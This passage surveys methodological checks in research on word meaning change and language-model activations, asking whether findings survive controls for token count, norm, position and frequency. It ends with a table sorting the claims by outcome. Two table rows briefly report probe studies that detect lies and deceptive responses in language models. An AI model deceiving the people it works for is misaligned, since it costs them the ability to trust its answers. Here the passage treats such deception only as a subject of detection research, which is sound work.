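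A journal retraction formally withdraws a paper. A revised preprint replaces an earlier version, which usually stays available. In a public self-correction, researchers report in a new work that one of their earlier claims was wrong or too strong, and the old paper stays published.

No journal retraction attributed to length, norm or position has turned up in preprint archives or on the web, though medical databases may contain one. The lack of retractions is weak evidence about how often findings fail, because journals rarely retract a paper just because someone has found a better explanation for its results. In the closest case to a revised preprint, the critics who re-examined brain scores limited their published conclusions to three datasets after a reviewer of an earlier draft objected to broader ones.

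The clearest public self-correction concerns the law of prototypicality. The original study grouped the 7,000 most frequent words into clusters with similar meanings. A word's distance from its cluster's centroid correlated at more than 0.3 with how much the word changed over the next decade. As a control, the study also measured distances from random centroids, which predicted change significantly less well. But both sets of distances came from real historical text, so the comparison couldn't show how much of the measured change was noise.

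Two of the four authors, Dubossarsky and Grossman, then took part in the 2017 study. With frequency controlled, the coefficient for typicality was 0.22 in the real text and 0.21 in the shuffled text. They described the original effect as drastically reduced, but interpreted the five-point difference in explained variance as a small real effect. Dubossarsky included both papers in the thesis.

Li and colleagues and Velmurugan both describe results from their own first analyses that they rejected before publishing. The errors came from test data leakage and a term shared by two measurements, not from length. One weak example involves position. A forum post, which the site automatically rejected, reports that a success rate fell from 54.2% to 0.0% after its author stopped copying activations between prompts at mismatched token positions.

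### Specific phrases and equal token counts

Some researchers remove differences in length before measuring anything. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) studied how a model's activations change when a phrase becomes more specific, for example from "report" to "audit report" to "environmental audit report". The control phrases, such as "written report" and "written dated report", added words that describe a report without narrowing it to a special type. Each phrase appeared in 16 differently worded sentences.

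More specific phrases are usually longer. Godoy Ortiz therefore adjusted the sentences by hand, accepting some awkward wording, until the average length grew by only 0.2 to 0.8 tokens from the least to the most specific level. In all four models, making a phrase more specific moved its average activation farther from the starting point than adding ordinary description did. The 16 wordings also clustered more tightly.

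The specific and control sentences still differ by about one token. Going from 15 to 16 tokens reduces the variance of averaging noise by about 6%, so this difference is unlikely to explain a large gap. The difference matters more for the clustering result, which Godoy Ortiz found when averaging over the sentence. The measure of cluster size combines the spread along up to 15 directions, so slight reductions in each could add up.

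Word frequency is a more serious alternative explanation. The control phrases add details that a report is very likely to have, while the specific phrases add unusual ones, so the larger movement could come from rarer or less predictable words. Seven nouns, including "report", appear in both sets of phrases. This rules out differences between the nouns as the explanation in those cases, but not differences between the added words.

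### Repeating the analysis on two-token words

Researchers can also repeat an analysis on items with the same token count. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* that words with a specific meaning supply information to other words, while vague words receive it. For example, "Newton" gives a lot of information about who a sentence concerns, while the meaning of "he" depends on the context.

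One study tested about 800 words in ten models. To measure how informative a word is, the researchers inserted it into 150 questions and calculated how far the model's answers moved from the average over all words. To measure how much a word absorbs from its context, they placed it in 128 different sentences and compared its activations across them. More informative words had more similar activations across sentences, which suggests that they absorbed less from their context.

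Token count could produce this result because rare names often split into several tokens. Averaging a word's tokens before computing the cosine cancels some of the variation between sentences. With independent noise, a cosine of 0.60 for one-token words would become 0.75 for two-token words, even if every token absorbed the same amount. Cho and colleagues repeated both analyses using only two-token words and reached the same conclusions.

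Differences in token count therefore can't be the whole explanation. But common pronouns such as "he" are usually single tokens, so the restricted test probably leaves out some of the clearest examples of vague words. The test also doesn't control for frequency, and the researchers found that rarer words tend to be more informative by their measure.

### Other checks on norm, length and position

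*Everyone Was Right* (2026) tested whether a few oversized coordinates distort its breakdown of word activations into a part that depends on the word, a part that depends on its class (such as noun or verb), and the interaction between the two. In the deepest layer of three small models, the interaction's share was 9.5%, 12.2% and 10.4%. Rescaling every coordinate to a standard size left these figures unchanged to one decimal place and changed the share for word class by at most 0.2 percentage points. Oversized coordinates therefore don't explain these results, though models this small may have less extreme activations than larger ones.

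Dividing by token count is a weaker control but can still be informative. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) measured how far activations move from the end of one sentence to the end of the next in written reasoning. Sentences that an editing step removed as unhelpful moved the activations less than the sentences it kept, both in total and per token.

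If movement grows with sentence length but less than proportionally, shorter sentences would move the activations less in total but more per token, and longer sentences would do the opposite. A difference in average length alone therefore can't explain why both total and per-token movement were lower for the removed sentences, although a difference in how widely the lengths vary could. Position might also contribute if the removed sentences tend to come late in the reasoning.

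*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large effect of position on probes that identify which words are grammatically linked. In sentences that varied the distance between subject and verb separately from the nesting of clauses, accuracy had fallen by 0.4 when the two words were three places apart. A newer design, the Polar Probe, lost accuracy more slowly. The drop suggests that the probes rely partly on words being close together, but the model itself may also represent distant links less clearly, in which case some of the lost accuracy reflects a real property of the model.

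### The cases by outcome

The table groups the main cases by what happened to the original claim. Several rows come from the same study, so the cases aren't independent.

| Outcome | Claim | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by its authors | Typical members of a category change meaning less | Dubossarsky and colleagues | Almost the same coefficient in shuffled text |
| Corrected by its authors | A 2021 encoder contains little information about propositions | Li and colleagues | Disappeared when training and test data were separate |
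| Overturned by others | Words with more senses change faster | Dubossarsky and colleagues | Senses added one point of explained variance to frequency |
| Overturned by others | Untrained GPT2-XL processes language in a brain-like way | Hadidi and colleagues | Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the match |
| Overturned by others | A rule-based counter measures propositions | Li and colleagues | Correlation fell from 0.66 to −0.18 after controlling for token count |
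| Overturned by others | Numbers and animals are linked in a model's vocabulary | Velmurugan | Positive correlation in two Qwen3 models turned slightly negative among numbers of equal width |
| Reduced, but disputed | Frequent words change more slowly | Dubossarsky and colleagues; Rettenmeier | Mostly noise in the first study, a clear effect in the second |
| Reduced, but disputed | Larger language models grow more similar to image models under CKA | Gröger and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | Correlation with capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the result depends on the calibration |
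| Reduced | Trained GPT2-XL matches brain recordings | Feghhi and colleagues | Sentence length and position accounted for 39% and 61% of the match in two experiments |
| Reduced | Python is central to how code models represent programs | Diera and colleagues | No language was central in all three models after controls |
| Reduced | The spread of activations detects wrong answers | *The Illusion of Progress* | Little or no better than average answer length |
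| Reduced | A sparse autoencoder reproduces nearly all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B | Delisle and Tan | A third of the variance outside PC1 was missing |
| Reduced | Lies have a higher residual rank | Nyoma | The ratio of lies to honest answers fell from 1.49 to 1.33 |
| Reduced | Linear probes can read grammatical links | *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* | Accuracy fell sharply with distance |
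| Untestable in the given design | A model represents three kinds of reasoning differently | Sahoo and colleagues | Each kind came from only one benchmark |
| Untestable in the given design | A larger norm indicates more intensive reasoning | Zhang, Ding and colleagues | The compared answers differed in words and positions |
| Untestable in the given design | Hallucination changes the norm in GPT-2 | Korun | Prompts differed in length and word rarity |
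| Survived | Llama-2 has a bias towards English in its middle layers | Wendler and colleagues | The main evidence doesn't average over tokens |
| Survived | Probes separate safe from unsafe prompts | Tsatsos | AUROC of at least 0.88, against 0.51 for prompt length |
| Survived | Probes separate honest from deceptive responses | Hollinsworth and colleagues | Worked on most models after training on data balanced for length |
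| Survived | A trained add-on detects unsupported values in commands | Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | AUROC above 0.95 in all four length groups |
| Survived | Confidence in the first token predicts correct answers | Gabriel and Wang | Length accounted for at most 6.5% of the variance in confidence |
| Survived | Probes contain information about propositions | Li and colleagues | Partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 |
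| Survived | More specific phrases have tighter clusters of activations | Godoy Ortiz | Held with nearly equal token counts, but word frequency remains uncontrolled |
| Survived | Informative words absorb less from their context | Cho and colleagues | Same conclusion for two-token words |
| Survived | A word and its class interact in activations | *Everyone Was Right* | Almost unchanged after rescaling the coordinates |
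| Survived | Unhelpful reasoning sentences move activations less | *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* | Held per token, but position remains uncontrolled |
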